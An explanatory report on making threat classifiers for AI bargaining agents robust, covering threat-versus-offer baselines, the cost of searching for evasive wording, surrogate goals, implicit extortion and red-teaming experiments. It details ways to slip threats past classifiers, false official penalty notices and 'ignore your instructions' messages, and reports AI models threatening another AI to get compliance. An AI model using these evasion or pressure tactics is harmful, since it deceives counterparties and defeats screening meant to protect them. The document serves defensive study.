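# Defenses for keeping a threat classifier robust against strategic counterparties

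## Threats, offers and the cost of getting past a classifier

A threat classifier is a model, or a prompt given to a model, that labels a proposal as a threat or an offer before a bargaining agent responds to it. The agent is an AI system that negotiates for a person or company, perhaps over a supply contract or a dispute settlement. That person or company may want the agent to refuse coercive demands outright but consider ordinary proposals on their merits, so the agent needs a way to tell the two apart.

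The counterparty, meaning the other side in a negotiation, can be a human or an AI, honest or dishonest. A dishonest counterparty that suspects a classifier is screening its messages has a reason to reword a threat until it passes for an offer. Designers can make it harder to find wording that works in five main ways. They can keep the classifier secret; have several judges, or one picked at random, rule on each message; let the classifier abstain on doubtful messages and escalate them to a more capable decision-maker; train it on inputs that fooled it before; or have a person review the messages. How much these defenses help depends on what the classifier has to detect and on what the counterparty must spend or risk on each attempt.

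### The baseline test

Threats and offers have the same logical form, in which a speaker announces that some consequence will follow if and only if the recipient does a certain thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* illustrates this with the sentence "Your money or your life", which is a threat when a robber says it in an alley but could be a life-saving offer when it comes from a pharmaceutical company. Threats and offers differ in where a refusal would leave the recipient compared with some baseline.

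A threat here is a conditional announcement that is meant to change what the recipient does and leaves them worse off than the baseline if they refuse. An offer is a conditional proposal that leaves the recipient no worse off than the baseline if they refuse. The baseline is what would have happened to the recipient if the speaker had never made the threat or offer.

The test compares the outcome the recipient likes less with the baseline. A robber tells a passerby that he will harm her if she keeps her valuables. If he had said nothing and gone on his way, she would have kept them unharmed, so he has made a threat. A salesman tells a customer that she gets a vacation package if she pays and nothing if she does not. She was not going to get a free vacation anyway, so he has made an offer.

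*Coercive Offers* discusses formal definitions that Steiner published in 1975. Let *a* be how desirable it is for the recipient to comply, *b* how desirable it is to refuse, and *n* how desirable things would have been without the proposal. A proposal is an offer if *a* > *b* = *n*, a threat if *n* > *a* > *b*, and a mixture called a "throffer" if *a* > *n* > *b*. "Sell me your shop at a good price or I will burn it down" is a throffer. *Coercive Offers* objects that a bad offer, such as one dollar for a new car, is still an offer even though *b* exceeds *a*. The definitions above avoid this objection because they compare only *b* and *n*. If *b* is below *n*, the proposal is a threat however attractive the reward for complying, so throffers count as threats.

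The baseline is also not simply how things stood before the proposal. An ethics handout titled *Coercion* (2026) gives the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. If they refuse, they go without the goods, just as they would have if he had proposed no sale.

The definition also requires that a threat be "made in order to change what they do". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* distinguishes "I'm going to kill you", which announces harm without making a demand, from "If you touch that, I'll slug you", which is meant to change someone's behavior. Only the second gives a bargaining agent a demand to refuse. Implicit extortion, where a counterparty punishes and rewards without announcing any condition, also falls outside the definition.

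### A disputed baseline

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion", which started the modern debate, contains a case in which the test gives two answers about whether a proposal is a threat. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to anything the slave does. One day he says he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave does A.

Kiener's *Coercion*, an article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out both answers. The owner has made an offer if the baseline is statistical, meaning the course of events one would normally expect, because the slave expects a beating and now has a way to avoid it. He has made a threat if the baseline is moral, meaning the course of events morality requires, because nobody should be beating the slave. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two differ. The slave prefers the moral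 one, so the owner is threatening him.

Critics doubted that the recipient's preferences should settle the matter. Michael Gorr instead argued that if preferences count when the baselines diverge, they should count in every case. But customers would prefer free electricity, so by that reasoning a power company coerces people when it cuts them off for not paying their bills. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is still the usual starting point, chose a moral baseline. He held that a proposal is a threat if the speaker will make the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which often means violating their rights. The threat coerces only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice except to give in. This account has hard cases too. If a drowning swimmer has no right to be rescued, then on this account a passerby who demands a fortune for an easy rescue is not making a threat.

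Wertheimer also allowed that different baselines suit different questions. A court may want to know whether someone did wrong, but a bargaining agent has the narrower question of whether a policy of refusing will discourage the harm. Refusal can only discourage harm that the counterparty would not have done anyway. This favors the predictive baseline in the definitions above, even though the slave owner's proposal counts as an offer under it.

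A strategic counterparty could exploit this choice. A supplier might deliberately ship late for three months and then propose punctual delivery for a fee. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is the fourth month. David Zimmerman's account suggests a fix. He imagined an employer who offers a pittance to a destitute person on an island while preventing anyone from building a boat, and argued that the proposal should be compared with what the person's situation would be without that interference. For the supplier, that means setting the baseline before the first deliberate delay, which an agent cannot do if it sees only the latest message.

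### What the words leave out

The label therefore depends on a counterfactual about the speaker. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give a simple case. Alice announces that if Bob does not retreat from the local market, she will spend $100 on negative ads about his business. They treat this as a threat because the ads harm Bob and Alice would otherwise have no interest in running them. (Their remedy is to redirect such threats toward something harmless, which they call surrogate threats.)

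If the ads would instead bring Alice $150 in new sales, she would run them whatever Bob did, and the same message would be an offer to hold off in return for his leaving the market. A classifier that reads only the message cannot tell this offer from a threat. Asking Alice does not help much, since a threatener has every reason to say that she was planning the campaign anyway. Her past conduct is better evidence, as is whether she would lose money by running the ads. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, notes that carrying out an extortionist's threat usually hurts the extortionist, or at least brings no gain.

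Researchers who label negotiation transcripts have mostly worked from the wording. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) counts a message as a threat if it communicates that the speaker will make the other side's bargaining situation worse unless that side changes. "Lower your claim, or we will raise ours further" qualifies. An aggressive tone does not, and mentioning that talks may fail qualifies only if the speaker uses that possibility as leverage. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) has similar rules and excludes neutral explanations of the game, such as a warning that taking too much will void the round. Both sets of rules are much better than counting angry words, but neither checks what the speaker would have done otherwise, so Alice's message would get the same label in both versions of the story.

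Adding more rules about wording will not close this gap. *AgentTrust* (2026) makes the general argument about a related problem, screening AI agents' actions for danger. A pattern can match dangerous actions that have a fixed signature, but other actions are dangerous only because of the intent behind them. Each of these has a harmless twin that looks the same, so a pattern will either flag both or miss both. The two versions of Alice's message are twins of this kind.

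### Why refuse threats and weigh offers

*Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a second Alice and Bob, who own $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. If Bob believes her and thinks only about today, he should pay and keep $9,000. The payoffs resemble those of a trade, since both of them do better than if she presses the button.

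If Bob gives in to a threat, other people learn that threatening him works, so the concession may end up costing him far more than $1,000. A good bargain instead shows them that he is worth trading with. An agent that expects many negotiations therefore has a reason to refuse threats as a policy, even some that would be cheaper to pay, while considering offers one by one.

The argument for refusing threats is strong for agents with a reputation to protect, but not conclusive. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even between two agents that can read each other's source code. A threatener may give up if she foresees a refusal, but the recipient may give in if he foresees that she has bound herself to carry out the threat. Refusal works best when counterparties expect it and have not already committed to carrying out their threats.

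Weighing an offer means comparing it with the outside option, which is what the agent gets if it walks away. Language models are often poor at this. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) gave twelve models a fixed schedule of offers to find the point at which each began to reject. Only one model began rejecting at the point the outside option implied. Another accepted every offer in all 540 games, taking 10 points when it could have had a guaranteed 40. Two rejected nearly everything in a version of the game where accepting is always the better choice. An agent that makes such errors can respond badly to an offer even when the classifier has labeled it correctly.

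The classifier can make two kinds of error. A miss is a threat labeled as an offer. The agent then weighs the demand against the harm it would suffer by refusing, as Bob did, and may well give in. If it does, the counterparty gets the concession and learns that the wording works. A false alarm is an honest offer labeled as a threat. The agent refuses, loses whatever the deal was worth beyond its outside option, and may offend a well-meaning partner.

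### Why most alarms can be false

The balance between the two errors depends heavily on how common threats are. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are threats. Its classifier catches 95% of the threats and flags 2% of the honest offers as threats.

| | Flagged as threats | Passed as offers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest offers | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
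| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 flagged messages, about a third, are threats, so an agent that refuses everything flagged will turn away about two honest counterparties for every threatener. Compared with having no classifier, the agent avoids 95 misses but loses 198 honest deals. The classifier is therefore worth using if a miss does more than about twice as much harm as a lost deal.

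With 1,000 threats among the 10,000 messages, the same classifier would flag 950 threats and 180 offers, so 84% of its alarms would be correct. There are no good figures for how often bargaining agents receive threats, but AI counterparties may make them readily. In a 2026 benchmark from the research group Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML), one AI model needs a small piece of office work from another, which politely declines. The instructions don't call for pressure. Four of the six models tested, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, threatened the other AI's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. The two Claude models did so in 1 of 60. These counts are only a rough guide, because they rest on the models' own ratings of how much pressure each of their messages applied, not on a baseline test, and because the scenario involves a coworker refusing to do its job rather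 than a commercial bargain. They do suggest that a 1% threat rate could be too low in some settings.

The 95% catch rate is an average over a fixed collection of threats, but a counterparty who chooses the wording can look for threats that get through and send those.

### What a search costs

In computer security, the work factor of a system is the effort an adversary needs to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues for judging language models in a similar way, because a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it is worth the effort. The same reasoning applies to a threat classifier, and the arithmetic is simple.

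Say that a concession is worth *G* to the threatener. Each attempt costs *c* to write and send, and passes the classifier with probability *p*, independently of the other attempts. A caught attempt costs a further penalty *L*. Assume also that a threat that passes wins the concession. Searching then pays when

*pG* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*L*

The left side is the expected gain from one attempt and the right side is its expected cost. The threatener needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the search cost, meaning the total expected cost of getting one threat through, is (*c* + (1 − *p*)*L*)/*p*.

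Let *G* be $10,000, *c* be $20 and *p* be 0.01. These numbers are invented, and they favor the defender more than those in the table above, since this classifier stops 99 attempts in 100. With no penalty, the threatener expects to make 100 attempts at $20 each, so the search costs $2,000 and the expected profit is $8,000. A penalty of $100 for each of the 99 caught attempts adds $9,900. The search then costs $11,900, and the expected loss is $1,900.

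Both simplifying assumptions can fail. An agent that mistakes a disguised threat for an offer may still turn it down, which lowers the value of getting past the classifier. The attempts may also not be independent. If a counterparty learns from its failures, *p* rises over successive attempts, and in experiments language models do search for messages that win. With the $100 penalty, a rise in *p* from 1% to 1.2% is enough to make searching profitable again.

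A defense can change four quantities in this example. The simplest is the cost of a try, *c*. If *c* rises from $20 to more than $100, searching loses money even without a penalty. But that is more than a fivefold increase, and the price of having a language model write another message tends to fall.

Most people take a better classifier to mean one that lowers *p*, the chance of success. Without a penalty, the search remains worthwhile until *p* falls below 0.2% for a $10,000 concession, or below 0.02% for a $100,000 concession.

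The penalty for being caught matters a lot because the threatener incurs it so many times. A penalty above about $81 per caught attempt makes the search unprofitable. Breaking off talks or retaliating can also serve as the penalty. A recipient who breaks off talks after the tenth caught attempt cuts the threatener's expected profit from $8,000 to about $765. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob can retaliate with his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. But penalties also fall on people the classifier flags by mistake. At $100 per flagged message, the threateners in the table would pay $9,500 in total, and the honest counterparties $19,800.

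The last quantity is how many times the threatener can reuse a successful message. The $1,900 loss assumes that the message works only once. If it also works on a second recipient, the threatener collects $20,000 after spending $11,900 on the search and $20 on sending the message again, for a profit of $8,080. Reuse is easy when a company runs many copies of one agent behind the same classifier, because a message that gets past one copy will probably get past the others.

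## A threat detector built into a bargaining agent

Oesterheld and colleagues built a bargaining agent with a working threat detector and measured how the agent behaved. Few other experiments come this close to a threat classifier in use. The detector picks out one harmless kind of threat so that the agent can react to it as if it were harmful, not so that the agent can refuse it. This changes what a dishonest counterparty can gain by fooling the detector.

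### Redirecting a threat

In the example from the last section, Alice says she will spend $100 on negative ads about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose Bob lets an AI agent decide how to respond, and tells it to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as exactly as bad as her spending $100 on the ads. Preventing Alice from burning money is then a surrogate goal, a goal Bob gives the agent only so that threats will target it instead of something he cares about. The matching surrogate threat is "Leave the market or I will burn $100."

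Alice loses nothing by switching to the surrogate threat, because either threat costs her $100 to carry out and the agent is equally likely to give in to either. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the surrogate threat, Bob benefits because she has lost $100 and his business is unharmed. If the agent gives in, Bob loses the market, as he would have under the original threat. The surrogate threat is a threat according to the preferences Bob gave his agent, but by the baseline test it does not threaten Bob himself.

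Bob could instead commit his agent to refusing every threat. Oesterheld and colleagues see two advantages in the surrogate goal. It takes nothing from Alice, so she has no reason to resist it. Bob also does not have to judge how strong her bargaining position is, as he would if he paid her a fixed sum to leave him alone. The drawback is that threats still succeed as often as before.

Tobias Baumann, who proposed the idea in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), noted that a threatener might threaten both things at once to make the threat as big as possible. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, he added that Alice may know things about her own costs that Bob does not. If $100 of ads would bring her $40 in sales, they cost her only $60, and she will prefer threatening to run them over threatening to burn $100. Bob could have his agent yield as readily to a threat to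 burn $60 as to a threat to run $100 of ads, but that would make him cheaper to extort.

Alice also has to believe that the agent cares whether money is burned. People usually infer what someone values from their behavior, but a well-designed agent acts to prevent money from being burned only when someone threatens to burn it. A surrogate goal therefore works best when counterparties know about it. Baumann suggests building AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect.

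### Detect, translate, respond

The simplest way to install a surrogate goal is to describe it in the agent's prompt. Oesterheld and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired responses) and with a three-step procedure. Each step runs in a separate context, so the model doesn't see its reasoning from earlier steps.

In the detection step, the model answers a fixed list of questions: whether the text contains a coercive threat, what the threatened action is, whether that action involves literally burning banknotes, and whether the notes belong to the threatener. The message counts as a surrogate threat only if the model answers yes to every yes-or-no question.

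In the translation step, the model rewrites the message to replace the threat with a more ordinary one that would cost the threatener the same amount to carry out. It has to leave everything else unchanged, including any sign that the threatener is bluffing. In one example from the prompt, a bestselling author threatens to burn $500,000 unless a publisher adds $300,000 to the promotion budget. In the translated version, the author threatens to leave the publisher, which would also cost the author $500,000.

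In the response step, the model reads the translated message, or the original if the detector found nothing, and decides whether to give in. The translated message doesn't reveal that the real threat was to burn money. That information would give the model a good reason to refuse, since burning the money wouldn't harm the user. If detection and translation are perfect, the agent is certain to treat surrogate threats the same way it treats ordinary ones.

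This detector's task is easier than a general threat classifier's. Honest offers rarely mention burning one's own banknotes, so the topic alone is strong evidence of a threat. The topic of Alice's message about negative ads provides no such evidence. A model could do well at spotting burned money without being able to apply the baseline test.

### The scenarios

The researchers had GPT-4 draft 101 scenarios, then checked each one twice and corrected most of them. In one scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. Every scenario has three versions of the threat. In the default threat, ScamCo will spread damaging rumors about the restaurant. In the surrogate threat, it will burn as much money as spreading the rumors would have cost. In the pointless threat, it will spend that amount on something neither side cares about,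 such as baking pineapple pizzas.

The model responded to each version 20 times, and the researchers estimated its probability of giving in from the share of responses in which it did. The main measure compares the probability of giving in to the surrogate threat, after the researchers installed the surrogate goal, with the probability of giving in to the default threat before they did. They squared this difference for each scenario and averaged the squares. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

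Twenty responses make a small sample. If a model gave in to both threats exactly half the time, chance alone would typically put the two estimates about 16 points apart. The researchers therefore reduced the squared difference by the amount they expected from sampling error. The result is correct on average but can be negative when the true difference is close to zero.

The researchers also tested whether the surrogate goal would affect the agent's behavior when nobody was making a threat. An agent that cared too much about burned money might waste resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. They assembled 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody uses that possibility as a threat. Someone plans to burn the money in 266 of them, and the fire would be an accident in the other 950. Some scenarios use the word "threat" to mean a danger, as when a bush fire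 is threatening a house with money inside. The agent should decide all these cases just as it did before it had the surrogate goal.

### Giving in to pointless threats

In preliminary runs, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the experiment trivial. Others, even strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as much as to the default ones.

Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the training data is responsible, because it probably contains few pointless threats. If someone in a story demands $100 and threatens to bake very salty bread otherwise, they probably have some reason to think the other person would mind. The researchers changed the prompts to tell the models never to give in to a threat that does not harm the user, and always to give in to highly effective ones. The main results therefore come from models given these instructions.

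The preliminary finding matters for any agent that relies on a threat classifier. A pointless threat does not count as a threat under the baseline test, because refusing it leaves the recipient no worse off, so a classifier is correct to let it through. If the agent then gives in, the counterparty wins a concession without disguising anything. Checking only the classifier's labels would miss this weakness, so the tests should also cover how the agent responds to the messages that pass.

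### How the methods compared

| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and default threats | Change in decisions when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, answering at once | Much worse than the other methods | More than 10 points |
| Simple prompt, reasoning first | Much worse than the other methods | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

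The figures in the last column are approximate because the researchers converted them from squared differences. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. GPT-3.5 also often refused the translation step, which left usable three-step results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning and the three-step method left responses to default threats almost unchanged, but the simple prompt changed them. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions.

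The three-step method has small side effects because messages that the detector does not flag reach the response step unaltered. Most of the change in the last column should therefore come from false detections. The column does not measure the detector's false-alarm rate, which may be higher, because the detector can wrongly flag a message without changing the agent's final decision.

Oesterheld and colleagues published the paper in April 2026, but the models it used date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models would probably be better at both detecting threats and writing them. The experiment did not include a threatener who could adapt to the detector. The researchers wrote subtler versions of the threats, but the reported results do not use them. In one, a businessman who wants a city contract tells the mayor that "someone may find it interesting to start a little investigation". The error figures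 are therefore weak evidence of how the detector would cope with a counterparty trying to mislead it.

### Which mistake the threatener wants

If an agent refuses everything that its classifier labels a threat, a threatener, Alice, benefits from evading detection, but if the agent has a surrogate goal, evading detection hurts her. An undetected surrogate threat reaches the response step untranslated, so the model reads that Alice will burn her own money. Its instructions tell it to ignore threats that do not harm the user, so she gets nothing. She therefore has an incentive to state as clearly as she can that she will burn banknotes, that they are hers, and how many she will burn.

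A counterparty can cheat by making the surrogate threat look worse than anything she could really do. For example, a stranger might have $100 to burn but no practical way to harm Bob. The simple prompt tells the agent to treat $1,000 burned like $1,000 spent on harming the user financially, and the translation step turns burned money into some ordinary threat of equal cost. Either method could give the stranger a credible threat she would otherwise lack. She could also claim to have money she doesn't have, and a model given only her message cannot check.

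Oesterheld and colleagues did not test for this kind of cheating. A test would need a threatener who could choose both the wording and the amount. A designer who wants the agent to refuse threats should instead look mainly for ordinary threats that the detector misses. Some agents would need both kinds of test. The researchers mention that Bob could make his agent less willing to give in to default threats than to surrogate ones, which would encourage Alice to switch. It would also give her a reason to disguise any default threat she still made.

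### What a disguised threat must still convey

A threatener who wants the classifier to miss her threat must still persuade the agent to give in. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book on military coercion, the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat cannot work on someone who does not hear or understand it. If she disguises the threat so well that the agent does not notice it, the agent has no reason to give in.

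Schelling also explained why a threat meant to make someone act needs more detail than one meant to stop them from acting. "Stop where you are" needs little explanation, but "Go back" raises the question of how far. Most threats against a bargaining agent demand that it do something, such as pay or sign a contract, so the threatener has to convey what she wants, how much of it and by when. She must also give some assurance that she will hold off if the agent complies, because otherwise it has no reason to comply.

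The threatener can state her price, deadline and promises openly, since honest offers contain them too. But she needs to hide that refusing will leave the agent worse off than if she had never written, and the prospect of that harm is also what would make the agent give in. If the classifier and the agent understand the message in the same way, wording that hides the harm from the classifier also hides it from the agent. The agent will see an unattractive offer and turn it down, so the last section underestimates how much searching this threatener must do.

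The argument weakens when the classifier and the agent interpret messages differently. A company may use a small, cheap model to screen messages for a more capable agent, which can catch hints that the small model misses. The agent may also have more context. If it has a record that a supplier's deliveries stopped after an earlier disagreement, it can recognize a polite reference to "keeping deliveries reliable" as a possible threat that a classifier would miss if it saw only the latest message.

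The classifier and the agent may need different amounts of certainty before they act, even when both understand a message equally well. *Logic of indirect speech*, a paper on why people hint instead of speaking plainly, considers a driver who offers a police officer a veiled bribe. A corrupt officer will recognize the bribe and can accept it, but an honest officer may be unable to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. Like the honest officer, a classifier designed to avoid false alarms lets doubtful messages pass, but the agent may find the same messages worrying enough to pay.

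Suppose a vague message demands $10,000 and hints at $50,000 of damage. If the agent thinks paying would prevent the damage but bring no other benefit, it does better to pay whenever it thinks the threat is more than 20% likely to be real. If the classifier flags only messages it scores as more than 50% likely to be threats, a threatener can succeed with any wording that keeps both the agent's and the classifier's estimates between 20% and 50%.

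Vague threats can work when the perceived probability of a threat lies between *D*/*H* and *t*, where *D* is the demand, *H* is the possible damage and *t* is the classifier's threshold. For a $10,000 demand and $1 million of possible damage, the lower limit is 1%. The designer can lower the threshold for messages that hint at severe harm, but the agent will then turn away more honest counterparties.

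The threatener can also mislead both the classifier and the agent without being vague. To give in, the agent needs to see that refusing would be harmful, but it does not need to recognize the message as a threat. Alice can describe the ads in detail and still pass off her threat as an offer by lying about the baseline, as in the last section, because a clear description of the harm does not expose the lie. If the classifier and the agent both believe her, the agent may well accept.

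### Punishment without a threat

Sometimes a threatener can leave the harm out of her messages. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described such a strategy in *Implicit extortion*. A manipulator hurts the target every time it fails to do what she wants, without announcing that she will. A target that learns from experience eventually finds that complying gives better results.

In the most blatant example, a manipulator asks the target for $100 every day and launches a cyberattack on any day the target does not pay. A person would recognize this as extortion. A simple reinforcement learning system, which repeats whatever actions have brought it good results, might learn only that paying is the best strategy.

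Christiano works out when this is profitable. Suppose the manipulator demands $100 each time, and each attack costs her $500 and does $150 of damage to the target. The target has learned to pay, but it still refuses one request in ten because it sometimes experiments with other actions. Over ten requests, the manipulator collects $900 and carries out one attack, for a profit of $400. The target keeps paying because the $100 payment is less than the $150 of damage. The manipulator would break even if the target refused one request in six, and she would lose money if it refused more often.

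A target that always refused would suffer $1,500 of damage over ten requests, but the attacks would cost the manipulator $5,000 and bring her nothing, so she would have a strong reason to stop. However, a target that is still learning suffers the damage immediately and benefits from a reputation for refusing only much later, when it may already have learned to pay.

The manipulator spends the most at the start, when the target still refuses most requests. If teaching the target to pay took 20 attacks, they would cost her $10,000, and at an average profit of $40 per request she would need 250 more requests to recover it. *Implicit extortion* describes a cheaper way to begin. She can send the target $20 every time it sends her $10, reduce the reward once paying has become a habit, and only then start to punish refusals. A classifier that judged each message separately would find no threat,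 because the early messages would be real offers and the later ones only requests.

This is consistent with Schelling's point that a target must understand the consequences of refusing, because the target can learn them from events instead of words. Schelling described how a defender can inflict growing losses on an attacker, so that the threat becomes clear as the defender carries it out.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, found that one language model can steer another without sending it messages. Two copies of a small model played simple games in which each could only choose between two moves. The researchers retrained one copy, an ordinary learner, after every 20-round game to improve its own score. They trained the other, the "shaper", only after a series of five games, so that it could learn how its moves affected what its opponent learned.

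The game closest to extortion was Chicken, in which each player either swerves or goes straight, and both do very badly if neither swerves. Two ordinary learners averaged 2.00 points per round each, and one or the other ended up swerving. The shaper stopped swerving early in training, and its opponent learned to give way. The shaper then averaged 2.98 points and its opponent 1.01. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two ordinary learners scored 1.00 each, the shaper scored 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. The shaper cooperated just enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually cooperated less, which is closer to Christiano's method of starting with rewards.

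These results show that the mechanism can work, but the conditions favored the shaper. Garcia Segura and colleagues used a single small model and games with only two moves, and they retrained the opponent on the same games in which the shaper was manipulating it. An agent with a fixed policy and no memory of earlier negotiations would not learn to pay in this way. An agent might if its developer regularly retrains it on its past negotiations, or if it keeps notes on which responses worked out badly.

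Implicit extortion also requires repeated dealings with the same target, so it is of little use in a single negotiation. A blatant version leaves an obvious pattern in the records, with an attack after every refusal. In another of Christiano's examples, a manipulator runs a smear campaign every time a company changes its product. This pattern is much harder to interpret, because the company may be unable to tell the campaign from real customers disliking the changes. The agent's developers could stop it from learning to avoid whatever seems to cause trouble, but then it would also fail to learn when customers really were unhappy. Christiano considers this kind of learning too useful to give up and knows of no general remedy.

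## Two experiments in which a counterparty searches for winning messages

Christiano's manipulator keeps manipulating the target until it pays. A counterparty can also leave the target as it is and improve its own messages by trying many and keeping those that earn the most. Two research groups ran such experiments in 2026. Neither gave its agents a threat classifier, and the counterparties could hurt the other side only by refusing a deal or talking it into a bad one. The results therefore concern misleading offers more than threats, but they show how quickly a search can find messages that work against a language model.

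### Profit as the only signal

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, had one language model, the attacker, bargain against another, the target, which never changed. The attacker was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and its initial prompt contained only an explanation of the game and an instruction to maximize its own payoff. A search program then wrote three variants of each prompt in a small pool, tested each variant in several games against the target, and kept the four with the highest average profit. After five rounds, it picked the best one.

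These settings allow about 60 variants at most, so the search is small. It is also simple to run because Wang and colleagues needed only the attacker's score, while most automated methods for finding weaknesses in language models need a judge, often another model, to read each transcript and decide whether the attack worked. Nobody told the attacker to deceive the target or gave it a list of tricks to try.

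A threatener could use the same method against a classifier, even without knowing that the classifier exists. A threat earns nothing if the classifier blocks it or the agent overlooks it, so keeping the most profitable messages selects for wording that gets past the classifier and still makes the agent give in.

The researchers used four games, each lasting at most ten turns. In the ultimatum game, the players divide a fixed sum. In the auction, two bidders who both value an item at 30 each submit one sealed bid, and the higher bidder pays what it bid. In the trading game, a buyer who values something at 80 bargains with a seller whose cost is 40. In the funding game, two players each gain 70 if their secret contributions to a shared project add up to at least 100, and both get their money back if the total falls short.

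### Losing money by agreeing

The damage is clearest in the ultimatum game. The players have 100 to split, and either can propose a division. Each has a reservation value of 30, meaning a share below 30 leaves it worse off than no deal. A player's surplus is its share minus 30, so any agreement creates a joint surplus of 100 − 60 = 40. Without an agreement, both players get zero surplus.

The two players' surpluses add up to 40, so an even split gives each of them 20. If the attacker's surplus is above 40, the target's must be negative. For example, when the attacker takes 95 of the 100, its surplus is 65 and the target's is −25, whereas the target could have had a surplus of zero by refusing.

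| Target model | Attacker's surplus before the search | Attacker's surplus after the search | Target's surplus after the search | Target's surplus with added prompt rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
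| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

Each figure is an average over 20 games. Before the search, the attacker earned about what an even split would give it. Afterwards, it averaged more than 40 against five of the six targets. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 out of 100 every time.

The attacker's average of slightly less than 40 against GPT-5.2 makes the model look safer than it is, because the average appears to include games that ended without a deal. For the other five models, the attacker's and target's surpluses add up to 40, as they must when every game ends in a deal. For GPT-5.2 they add up to only 26, which is what 13 deals in 20 games would produce. If so, the attacker averaged about 60 in those 13 deals and the model lost about 20 in each. GPT-5.2 would then have avoided a bad deal about a third of the time and otherwise lost nearly as much as the weakest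 model.

The attacker also gained in the other games. Against GPT-5.2, its average surplus rose from 17.85 to 36.75 in the trading game, from 16.5 to 31.30 in the funding game and from 7.62 to 16.80 in the auction. In the funding game, GPT-OSS-120B paid the whole 100 for a project worth 70 to it.

The conditions favored the attacker. It could practice against the exact model it would later face, and the target never punished a failed attempt or permanently broke off contact. In the search-cost formula, the penalty *L* was zero, and the only cost of each attempt was running two language models. A real counterparty would have to practice on the live agent, where failures may have consequences, or on a copy of it.

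### Pressure, false rules and invented penalties

Wang and colleagues grouped the attacker's messages by similarity. Some used hard but ordinary bargaining tactics, such as an extreme opening demand, a false deadline or a claim to have reached a fixed limit. Others misstated how the game calculated its payoffs. In others, the attacker posed as an official or as part of the testing software and invented penalties for haggling or refusing.

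The researchers write that the attacker did not rely mainly on jailbreaks, which are messages designed to make a model abandon its instructions. But in three of the four games, at least one group of messages told the target to ignore its earlier instructions or strategy, and in the auction some messages gave it false official orders to bid almost nothing. The researchers do not break down the attacker's profit by tactic, so it is hard to know how much came from bargaining and how much from such commands.

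The invented penalty notices come closest to a disguised threat. They state that refusing will bring harm, but attribute the harm to an existing rule that somebody else enforces. A target that believes the notice will take it for information about the situation rather than pressure from the other player. A classifier that looks for a speaker promising to do harm could make the same mistake. But the penalties were fictional, so the target could have ignored them without being harmed, whereas a real threatener can carry out her threat.

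### Prompt rules and a fixed attacker

To improve the target model, Wang and colleagues then collected the games in which it had done worst, asked it to summarize its recurring mistakes as a short list of rules, and put the list at the start of its prompt. GPT-5.2's average surplus rose from −13.10 to 9.30, and all six models ended above zero (last column of the table).

The rules did not fully restore GPT-5.2's earnings. Before the search, the attacker took 20.25 on average, which left up to 19.75 for GPT-5.2. With the rules, GPT-5.2 earned about half of that 19.75.

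The researchers measured this improvement against the same attacker whose games had produced the rules. The result shows that the target had learned to resist known tricks, but a real counterparty would search for new messages once the old ones stopped working. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) makes the same objection to safety tests in general, arguing that they hold one side fixed when both sides would keep adapting. Wang and colleagues discuss attackers that searched again after the target had its rules only in a remark in their conclusion. They say preliminary evidence suggests that the improved targets still do well in most settings, while a minority of cases need further rounds of attack and repair. They give no figures, so the size of the lasting benefit is unknown.

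### Thirty thousand strange strategies

A counterparty can also search by generating many varied strategies in advance. Huang, Payne and colleagues did this at Microsoft Research in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (2026). When they simply asked language models for manipulative bargaining tactics, they got familiar ones. So they gave a model 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects from game theory to Soviet history, and had it turn each into about 12 strategies, for a total of roughly 30,000.

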